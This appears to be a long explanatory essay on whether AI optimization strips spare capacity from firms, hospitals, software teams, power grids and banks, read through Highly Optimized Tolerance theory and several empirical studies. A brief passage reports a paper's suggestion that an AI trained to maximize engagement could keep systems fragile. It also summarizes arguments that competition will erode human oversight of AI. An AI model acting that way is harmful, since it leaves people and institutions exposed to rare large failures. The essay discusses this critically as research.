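The advantage depends on disturbances coming one at a time. If fires break out in the valley and on the hillside at the same time, and the crew divides its effort, the loss in each place rises from 3 to 7. Sharing beds between hospitals helps when one is full and its neighbor isn't, but does little in an epidemic that fills them all. The crew also has to arrive in time and know how to fight the fire. Toyota's suppliers spent days learning to make the valves it needed, and a cheap stock of valves would have kept its lines running in the meantime.

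## Is AI removing spare capacity from organizations and infrastructure?

Toyota recovered from the Aisin fire because its suppliers could switch machines and workers to a new part. Firms that adopt AI hope to do the same work with fewer people in less time, and could lose some of this spare capacity without noticing. Researchers have measured changes in hiring, doctors' skills and how closely people check computer code since AI tools spread. Most of these measurements come from ordinary conditions, when spare capacity is hard to tell from waste.

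### Fewer beginners

Company announcements are better evidence of intentions than of effects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites news reports that Shopify's chief executive told staff to show that AI couldn't do a job before asking for more people, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. A rule like Shopify's directly discourages slack, because managers can rarely justify spare staff by pointing to current work.

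Some firms have reversed their cuts. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would replace 45 call-center workers with an AI voice assistant, then withdrew the plan within weeks and apologized. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. A year later its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring people again. Both firms seem to have cut below what ordinary demand required, a mistake that quickly leads to complaints and long waits. A firm that cut the staff needed only in rare emergencies might get no such warning for years.

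Payroll records are better evidence. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at US firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks language models could take over or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of a general loss of staff.

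Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three, so it is 19% lower in the most exposed groups than if it had kept pace with the others. Firms created this gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, since departures fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Older workers show no comparable gap.

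Any effect on reserves of experienced workers will take years to appear. A firm that hires fewer beginners may lose little output now, but most of the experienced people it could call on in ten years are today's beginners. If an occupation took in a fifth fewer beginners every year and nobody joined mid-career, it would eventually have about a fifth fewer experienced workers.

The size and cause of the gap are disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that critics objected as soon as the first version came out in August 2025. One objection is that exposed occupations employ more graduates, who may have had other troubles since the pandemic. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample it shrinks from 19 to 6, which is too small to distinguish from zero.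 They reply that education may be part of how AI has its effect, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach.

Timing is another problem, because occupations exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic. The relative position of their young workers has fallen by about 30 points since mid-2020, but about 13 of those points only undid the boom. Between 2022 and 2024, the payroll data show a gap of 13.2 points, while a US government survey shows 2.2, with a margin of error that includes zero.

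Lambert and Schindler attribute much of the pattern to remote work, which may make firms less willing to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to their own data and found that AI exposure still predicted a falling share of young people among new hires. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements.

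SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022, which is early for AI to be the main cause. The fall in junior hiring looks real, at least at the larger firms that dominate the ADP data, but how much of it AI caused is uncertain. An organization's future reserves depend more on whether hiring recovers than on why it fell.

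### Skills that people stop using

A human fallback also depends on people who can still do the job without the machine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied this at four centers in Poland where doctors perform colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centers introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and they switched it on only on dates set by a randomized trial.

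The team compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

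The AI was used on random dates, but the before-and-after comparison was not randomized, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after the team adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per patient did not change, so the doctors may have missed mostly less dangerous growths. The doctors also still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived, so if lack of practice caused the drop, it did so surprisingly fast.

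In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found no other direct evidence of lost skills.

A newer and larger study found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

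| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI. After the team adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was measurably better or worse at the end than at the start. The two studies used different AI systems and measures, so they may not conflict. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from AI even while they had it, and perhaps never came to rely on it. The Norwegian result also can't rule out a modest decline among the experienced doctors. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better without it, but they studied only six doctors.

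If the Polish result is right, the trade-off resembles the one in HOT. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose a clinic gains 8.1 points when the AI is running and loses 6.0 when it isn't. Its average rate rises if the AI runs for more than about 43% of patients. A clinic that uses AI for almost everyone would find more adenomas overall, but fewer than it used to on days when the system failed.

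### Who checks the code?

In software, spare attention protects against mistakes. Programmers submit changes to a company's code as pull requests, which colleagues review before the changes merge into the product. He et al. studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

The company reached that point in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He and his colleagues attribute only part of this increase to AI. Their main estimate, which compares developers in the same months, is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46.

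Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. In the simple queue model, a reviewer who spends 45% of the day on reviews has, on average, less than one pull request waiting or under review. If that share doubles to 90%, the average rises to nine. The company avoided a backlog by having much of the work bypass its human reviewers.

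| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Humans approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, though the share that failed to merge rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. They read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects and serious incidents.

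A flat revert rate is weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose one change in 10,000 used to cause a severe failure and thinner review triples the risk. In 50,000 changes, severe failures rise from 5 to 15. If the company normally reverts 2% of its changes, the extra failures raise that rate only to 2.02%, too little to notice. The rate also counts a misspelled button and a day-long outage equally. A flaw that appears only under unusual conditions may stay in the code for years before anyone has a reason to revert it. Even if the risk per change stays the same, a company that makes three times as many changes should expect three times as many severe failures.

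The company may not be typical, since it gave its engineers unlimited AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry. But reviewers elsewhere also appear to be giving code less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from early 2024 on, and found that human comments per thousand lines of code fell whether or not AI had written the code. A fall in comments is weaker evidence than a fall in reviews, since a longer change doesn't necessarily need more comments. People were also about 8 percentage points less likely to review AI-written changes, but that difference disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors differently.

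Another study found more human effort per change. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026), Zhong and colleagues found in 278,790 review conversations that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Both findings could be true if reviewers work harder on the changes they examine and skip more of the rest. In both cases, reviewers would have less time to spare for an unexpected problem.

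### When data centers leave the grid together

In the clearest infrastructure case, there was plenty of spare capacity, but all of it was private. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a protective device failed on a high-voltage line in the eastern United States. The line's controls cut the power and tried several times to restore it, causing six voltage drops within 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. The grid's protection worked correctly each time, but demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts.

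NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found that all of this demand came from data centers that had switched themselves to backup power. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, attributes most of the loss to a rule in the data centers' controls. If the controls detect a set number of voltage drops within a set time, typically three within a minute, they switch the data center to backup power until someone reconnects it to the grid by hand. The third drop came 16 seconds after the first, and at that moment about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours.

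A sudden loss of demand is dangerous because power plants are then producing more than is being used, which raises the grid's frequency and voltage. Operators had long planned for the sudden loss of large power plants, but not for losing this much demand at once. The grid still handled it without much trouble. The frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 cycles per second and settled in about four minutes, and operators switched off some equipment to bring the voltage down.

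Since then the events have grown. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reports a second loss of about 1,500 megawatts in February 2025 and one of about 3,800 on July 22, 2026, the largest in its history. In the 2026 event, a first group of data centers disconnected after a line failed, and the resulting rise in voltage caused a second group to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell by almost 4%. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, while the standards allow 30.

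Shalin Savalia, an engineer who designs data-center power systems at Amazon, writes in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that a cautious setting is sensible for a single data center, because switching to batteries costs almost nothing and losing power to its computers is very expensive. But the industry copied the same designs from site to site, so thousands of devices now react to the same event at the same moment, which can disturb the grid even though each building is well protected.

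In the forest with many owners, one owner's firebreak also helps the neighbors, whereas a data center that disconnects passes a disturbance on to its neighbors.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to AI, because neither NERC nor PJM reports what the computers were doing, and data centers also run websites, business software and storage. AI adds to the growth in their demand, and NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) says such loads are hard to forecast and plan for. A week before the July 2026 event, federal regulators ordered NERC to write its first enforceable standards for these loads by the end of the year. The rules on how large a voltage drop a data center must tolerate will probably come in 2027. Savalia thinks better settings would solve part of the problem, although some existing equipment can't be adjusted.

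### One supplier for many users

Users of cloud and AI services often share a supplier without knowing it. On October 20, 2025, a fault in the automated system that manages internet addresses for one of Amazon's databases disrupted much of the company's cloud service in Virginia and many apps and websites that depend on it. On November 18, an oversized configuration file crashed software across the network of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. People lost access to ChatGPT and its competitor Claude at the same time.

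AI caused neither failure. But in the Cloudflare outage, a firm that kept one AI assistant as a backup for the other could have lost both, much as Ariane 5 lost both computers. Public accounts of such outages list the services that went down but seldom include how many users had another way to work, so they don't show whether reliance on AI made the harm worse.

### How AI could add slack

AI can also reduce the cost of keeping enough spare capacity, for example by improving forecasts. Grid operators keep some generating capacity in reserve in case demand is higher than they expected or wind and sunshine are weaker. Suppose an operator with a demand of 100,000 megawatts keeps a reserve of three times its typical forecast error. If the typical error is 2% of demand, the reserve is 6,000 megawatts. If an AI model halves the error, 3,000 megawatts gives the same protection against a bad forecast.

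The operator can cut its reserve, or keep the old reserve and be safer than before. If it cuts the reserve, it has 3,000 fewer megawatts for anything the forecast doesn't cover, such as a cold spell that stops several plants at once. Operators also hold reserves for the loss of their largest plant, which limits the danger. It is unclear how much AI forecasts have changed the reserves operators hold.

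AI may also let people fill in for one another. At the company He and colleagues studied, managers increased their pull requests by about 86% when they began using AI, the largest gain of any group, though many of them had written little code before. With AI, the inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in more of their patients. If these gains hold in a crisis, an organization could draw on more people when its specialists are overwhelmed, as Aisin did when its accounting staff helped in the factories. On-call workers can also provide spare capacity. When Klarna returned to hiring, it planned to use remote workers with flexible hours, who could in principle cover busy periods without being idle the rest of the time.

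AI could also speed up recovery. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold at the company He and colleagues studied, a larger increase than for pull requests overall, though they couldn't tell how many of the bugs came from AI-written code. A team that can write a repair in minutes needs less protection against bugs that are easy to undo. But AI-written changes at the company took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging, so in an emergency the team would probably be short of people who could judge whether a repair was safe.

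Whether any of this gain becomes slack depends on how managers use it. The company set its target in terms of output and used its extra capacity to produce more. A manager who wanted slack would have to leave some of the gain unused and defend that decision in years when nothing went wrong.

Capacity from AI also has to be available when people need it. The owner in the woodland example paid for the fire crew by cutting no firebreaks on the hillside or in the valley. If the crew doesn't come, a fire in either place burns the whole strip. An organization that relies on an AI service in place of stocks, backup staff or training takes the same risk, and one outage can cut off all its departments at once.

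### A test before automating

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), from an AI research group at the bank Santander, propose a way to decide which jobs should keep a human in *When Not to Automate*. They argue that ordinary cost calculations leave out the knowledge and backup that are lost when a job is automated.

Under this protocol, a firm checks each job in five steps and stops at the first one the job fails. Automation must first save at least 15% of the cost. The firm then scores four risks from 0 to 1, each of which must stay below 0.70: loss of unwritten knowledge, loss of resilience, exposure to regulation, and loss of trust among customers and staff. A person keeps the job if automation saves too little or either of the first two risks is too high. If the regulatory risk is too high, AI does the job under human supervision. If the trust risk is too high, AI assists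 but a person decides. A job that passes every step can still require supervision if its weighted average risk is 0.60 or more.

The resilience score is

RR = 0.35 × RC + 0.35 × AD + 0.30 × CR.

RC is high when there is no manual backup or a breakdown would quickly do harm, AD reflects the job's role in handling new threats and unusual cases, and CR rises with the number of automated systems that depend on the job. In one of the paper's examples, invoice entry scores only 0.23, and the firm automates it. Deciding which incidents need urgent attention scores 0.82, so a person keeps that job even though automating it would halve the cost.

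Because the formula adds its three parts together, a job can have the worst possible scores for recovery and dependent systems and still pass with 0.65 if its AD score is zero. The formula counts the systems inside the firm that depend on a job but leaves out whether competitors use the same AI supplier, and a failure at a shared supplier can remove everyone's backups at once. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also assume by default that the resilience risk falls by 0.02 a year as AI becomes more reliable. Greater reliability could instead raise the risk if it leads firms to stop practicing their manual procedures.

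Nobody has yet shown that the protocol works. Its examples are stylized jobs, and its weights and thresholds come from the opinions of the lab's experts. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues have started comparing it with past automation decisions but have no results, and they say a proper test would need several institutions and at least five years of outcomes. They haven't measured whether two people scoring the same job would agree.

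A firm could test its fallback more directly by switching the AI off on randomly chosen days and measuring how well people do without it. Budzyń and colleagues could detect the drop only because the Polish centers had such days as part of a trial. These days would also give people practice, though the Polish doctors had plenty of practice and their detection rate still fell.

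## What does the theory predict for institutions and infrastructure optimized by AI?

If an organization uses AI to reduce its average loss while its total protection stays the same, HOT predicts that routine failures will become rarer or smaller. The largest failures should make up more of the total loss and happen where the organization judged the risk to be low. Performance should also drop more sharply when conditions change. Switching the AI off for a day would show how well staff cope without it, but not whether it has made the rarest failures worse.

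### What a stronger optimizer changes

Organizations used cruder tools to cut their average losses long before AI. In the woodland example, suppose the owner's old methods moved the firebreaks halfway from an equal split to the best one, and AI moves them the rest of the way. The chances of a spark are 0.90 by the road, 0.09 on the hillside and 0.01 in the valley.

| | Equal split | Halfway | Best split |
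|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from a fire by the road | 2.00 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Loss from a fire in the valley | 2.00 | 3.91 | 12.49 |
| Expected loss | 2.00 | 1.11 | 0.82 |
| Share of expected loss from the hillside and valley | 10% | 25% | 54% |
| Average loss if road and valley swap probabilities | 2.00 | 3.76 | 11.56 |

The first half of the move cuts the expected loss by 0.89 and roughly doubles the largest loss. The second half cuts the expected loss by only another 0.29 and more than triples the largest loss. Weak optimization methods can therefore leave a safety margin that nobody planned, and a stronger optimizer removes it for a small reduction in expected loss.

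The American Banker opinion article *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly* describes a margin of this kind. Banks have cut back the manual and rule-based processes they used before AI, so an outage could stall fraud checks and freeze loan approvals.

### Predictions and two rivals

HOT competes with two simpler ideas, that AI makes every failure rarer and that it makes every failure commoner.

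| Measure | HOT | Condition for HOT's prediction | AI makes every failure rarer | AI makes every failure commoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine failures | Fewer or smaller | AI minimizes the average loss | Fewer | More |
| Failures above a fixed large size, for the same activity | More | Protection is scarce and can't move between hazards | Fewer | More |
| Share of total loss from the largest failures | Higher | Some hazards are much rarer than others | Higher or unchanged | No clear change |
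| Where the largest failures happen | Where earlier assessments rated the risk low | Managers allocate protection by those ratings | No particular place | Wherever the organization uses AI |
| Performance after a large change in conditions | Worse than before AI | The change makes hazards judged rare more common | Better than before AI | Worse than before AI, as in ordinary conditions |

The share of the loss that comes from the largest failures is a poor test. If the owner with the best split gets 40% more firebreak, every fire does less damage, but the hillside and valley's share of the expected loss rises from 54% to 95% because roadside fires now do almost no damage.

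Counting failures above a fixed size works better. When the owner moves from the halfway split to the best one, the frequency of fires with losses of at least 3 rises from one in 100 to one in ten. Only HOT predicts both fewer routine failures and more large ones.

Under the PLR model's assumptions, optimization leaves the largest losses on the least likely events. The sharper drop after conditions change also follows mathematically, but only when the change is large. Under milder changes, the image classifiers that Miller and colleagues tested mostly kept their ranking. Comparing a bank or a ministry to the designer in the PLR model is only an analogy, because nobody there has a full list of possible events with their probabilities, and staff and money can often move from one problem to another.

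To separate the three ideas, researchers would need records of the size of each failure before and after an organization adopted AI, along with records from similar organizations that adopted it later. They would also need risk assessments written before the failures, to check whether the worst failures happened where managers expected little trouble. One organization's record would rarely be enough. If a utility has a severe outage every ten years, a doubling of the rate could take decades to notice.

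European banks may soon provide a suitable record, because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to report major technology incidents. The newsletter AI Pulse Daily Brief (2026) relays a count of more than 18,000 reports between January 2025 and March 2026. Many banks already used AI when this record began, so it has no clean period before AI use, but researchers could still compare banks that use AI heavily with those that use it lightly.

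### What bank losses show so far

McLemore and Mihov (2025), in *AI and Operational Losses*, come closest to measuring the tail. Operational losses come from fraud, lawsuits, system failures and mistakes, not bad loans. McLemore and Mihov had confidential records of 259,408 losses at large US banks and used online résumés to estimate the share of each bank's staff with AI skills. Their sample covers 36 banks from 2010 to 2018.

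Banks with one standard deviation more AI staff had 24% higher operational losses, or about $12 million more per quarter for the median bank. They also had more very large losses, such as those in the top 1% relative to bank assets. Banks that suffer losses might hire AI staff in response, so McLemore and Mihov also predicted each bank's AI staffing from its earlier hiring of science graduates from universities strong in AI research. Higher predicted staffing was still associated with higher losses.

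These findings count against the idea that AI makes every failure rarer, but they don't clearly support HOT. Banks with more AI staff had more frequent losses and larger losses on average, which fits the idea that AI makes every failure more common at least as well as it fits HOT. The tail would be heavier only if the largest losses rose faster than the rest. The study also left out losses below $20,000, so it would not show a fall in small routine errors. Losses from transaction-processing errors, which automation might be expected to reduce, had no significant relation to AI staffing.

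The cause may not be specific to AI. In *Financial Innovation and Risk*, Frame, McLemore and Mihov (2024) found that banks with more financial patents also had higher operational losses and more extreme ones. McLemore and Mihov adjusted for patents, but patents capture only part of how fast a bank is changing. In both studies, the relation was stronger at banks with weak risk management. The data end before banks could use today's language models.

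McLemore and Mihov cite contrary studies, in which AI made firms' sales, earnings and cash flows steadier and helped firms recover faster from natural disasters. Steadier ordinary results with more extreme losses would match HOT, but nobody has yet shown both in the same firms.

### A theorem about learning algorithms

One result is about AI directly, rather than by analogy with forests. In a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, an algorithm repeatedly chooses between options whose average payoffs it doesn't know, such as two layouts for a web page. Regret is the payoff the algorithm gives up compared with always choosing the best option. Testing an option that looks bad adds to the regret if it really is bad, but an algorithm that never tests it can't find out whether it has misjudged the option.

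Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, for any algorithm that does well across a whole class of such problems, the average regret must grow at least in proportion to log T, where T is the number of choices. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, proved that algorithms that reach this minimum have heavy-tailed regret. For nearly all continuous payoff distributions,

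P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x,

up to a limit set by T. This is a power law with a tail exponent of 1.

The reasoning is similar to that in the PLR model. Such an algorithm tests an option that looks bad just often enough to reduce the chance of having misjudged it to roughly 1 in T. If it has misjudged the best option, it loses a little on nearly every later choice, for a total loss proportional to T. Because this happens with a chance of about 1 in T, it adds only a constant to the average loss, which is small next to log T. An algorithm that minimizes average loss therefore gains nothing by testing more.

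Optimized algorithms also depend heavily on their assumptions. Fan and Glynn studied a standard algorithm designed for payoffs that follow a bell curve with a known spread. If the best option's payoffs vary more than the designer assumed, average regret can grow as a power of T, the number of choices, instead of as log T. That power approaches 1 as the true spread increases. For 10,000 choices, log T is about 9, while the square root of T is 100.

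More testing helps with both problems. If the algorithm explores twice as much, the tail exponent rises to 2, but average regret also increases.

These results establish claims A and B for algorithms that learn by trial and error to maximize an average payoff. A language model that drafts a maintenance schedule isn't such an algorithm, so for many current uses of AI the theorem again applies only by analogy.

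### Does faster re-optimization help?

AI can revise a design much more often than a planning department can, which helps when conditions change. If the road and the valley swap probabilities every 20 fires instead of every hundred, the woodland owner has about two fires to recut the firebreaks in time, down from 11. A fast system might manage that, but a yearly review would not.

Recalculating faster helps much less with rare events. If the chance of a valley fire rises from 1% to 3%, the owner still waits 33 fires on average for the first one, however often the AI recalculates. Over 200 fires, the change would produce only about six valley fires instead of two. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, makes the same point about finance. The financial system produces terabytes of data a day, but a country has a crisis only about once in 43 years, so AI will learn little about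 crises. Pooling 50 similar countries would give about one crisis a year, though these would often be a single crisis hitting many countries at once.

Jin and Lee (2025) argue in *Position* that AI safety should become "antifragile". They distinguish a fast loop, which improves decisions within the current model of the world, from a slow loop, which changes the model. If the model gives an event almost no weight, running the fast loop more often doesn't help. They want developers to keep the slow loop going with simulations, outside testers and reports of failures.

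Jin and Lee also argue that catastrophic failures are inevitable in complex systems. They rely on a theorem that, in any problem with at least three states and two steps, some set of mistaken beliefs would make a disastrous plan look best. The theorem shows that such beliefs are possible, but not that any particular organization holds them.

The writer Nassim Taleb introduced the word "antifragile" for things that gain from shocks. Jin and Lee use a more modest standard, calling a system antifragile if the gap between its performance and the best possible shrinks over time. According to *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), infrastructure researchers use the word largely as rhetoric and rarely define it in a measurable way.

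de la Chica, Vera and Rodríguez (2026), in *When Stress Becomes Signal*, did try to measure something related. They gave bank-risk questions to five systems built from language models, then added contradictory, excessive, ambiguous or outdated information. An automatic judge's scores fell by 32% to 35%, and no system improved. The system that merged several independent answers scored best on the original questions (0.84 out of 1) and worst on the altered ones (0.54). A single model call did best on the altered ones, with 0.57. This is the reversal that claim B predicts, but the differences are small and the questions artificial.

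A disturbance can also spread too fast for people to respond. VoxEU's *AI financial crises* warns that financial stress can now develop in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks, and that AI could calm a crisis or worsen it, depending partly on the objectives firms give it. In one mechanism Bouchaud describes, competition pushes market-makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, to accept margins that barely cover their costs. A small rise in volatility then makes them trade less, which raises volatility further.

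### When someone chooses the disturbance

Against a well-informed attacker, only the largest loss matters, and a stronger optimizer increases it. If an arsonist knows the layout, moving from the halfway split to the best split raises the owner's loss from 3.91 to 12.49.

Aldawsari and Pournaras (2025), in *Optimization under Attack*, studied software agents that jointly optimize city services such as energy and traffic while some of the agents are hostile. As the attackers' influence grew, the system went from resilient to vulnerable and finally collapsed.

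An attacker may also prefer to wait. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (2025) uses game theory to show when an adversary benefits from keeping a system fragile and waiting for a larger gain. It suggests that an AI system trained to maximize something like user engagement could end up doing the same without any hostility. That suggestion goes well beyond the model, which describes adversaries who plan ahead.

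### Arguments about society as a whole

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. States depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and willing cooperation. If AI replaces people in these roles, firms and governments will have less reason to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to force this replacement, because firms that insist on close human oversight would lose to firms that don't. They also expect AI to follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do.

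This argument is only loosely related to HOT. It describes a gradual loss of influence that doesn't require a rare disaster, and the problem is the goals institutions pursue. It is closer to the example of the recommendation system that optimized revenue and engagement and neglected well-being. The closest link to HOT is that institutions' dependence on people is, in a sense, a safety margin that nobody designed. According to the argument, this dependence has limited how much harm institutions can do, because those that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed.

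Income statistics might test this argument, though incident records can't. Labor's share of US GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, so a large and lasting fall as firms adopt AI would support the argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. HOT gives a reason to question that assumption, because one very large failure could lead governments to halt that progress.

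Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, argue that faster decisions, tighter connections and better optimization remove the delays that used to keep errors and conflicts local. Their examples include the 2010 Flash Crash, in which fast trading algorithms helped to cause a brief market collapse, the 2007–08 financial crisis, and supply chains during Covid-19. They recommend deliberately keeping some friction, such as waiting periods for large or irreversible decisions, and boundaries that stop a failure in one system from spreading to others.

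All of these examples ended badly, and Sornette and colleagues don't compare them with fast systems that coped or slow ones that failed, so the examples illustrate the mechanism without testing it. The mechanism is also closer to the models of inventories and train delays than to HOT, because the damage comes from connections and speed. Friction can also do harm, since a waiting period that stops a bad decision also delays a good one in an emergency.

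### Objections

One objection to applying HOT here is that real institutions are far from any optimum. They probably are, and this affects when the theory's predictions should come true. An organization that starts far from the best design can make large gains with little added fragility, as the owner does in the first half of the move. The largest loss rises sharply only near the end. Data from the first years of AI adoption could therefore show every failure becoming rarer even if HOT is right, which makes the theory harder to refute. For a fair test against the rival theory, HOT's supporters would need to say in advance how close to the optimum an organization has to be for their predictions to apply.

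Rules require reserves in banking, electricity and other industries, and such rules can work well. If a rule gives each strip of woodland at least 15% of the firebreaks, the best design that obeys it has a largest loss of 5.7 instead of 12.5, and the expected loss rises only from 0.82 to 0.90. But the owner who had moved only halfway was giving the valley 20%, and a strong optimizer would cut that to the required 15%. A rule also covers only the hazards its writers thought of, which for grid operators did not include so many data centers disconnecting at once.

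People can give an AI system a risk-averse objective, as Newman, Girvan and Farmer did with their COLD forest. A computer can minimize the average squared loss about as easily as the average loss. A risk-averse objective would weaken HOT's prediction about large failures. AI strengthens this objection more than any other, because one change to a program's objective can alter thousands of decisions. But someone has to choose that objective, and a manager whose bonus depends on this year's average cost has little reason to.
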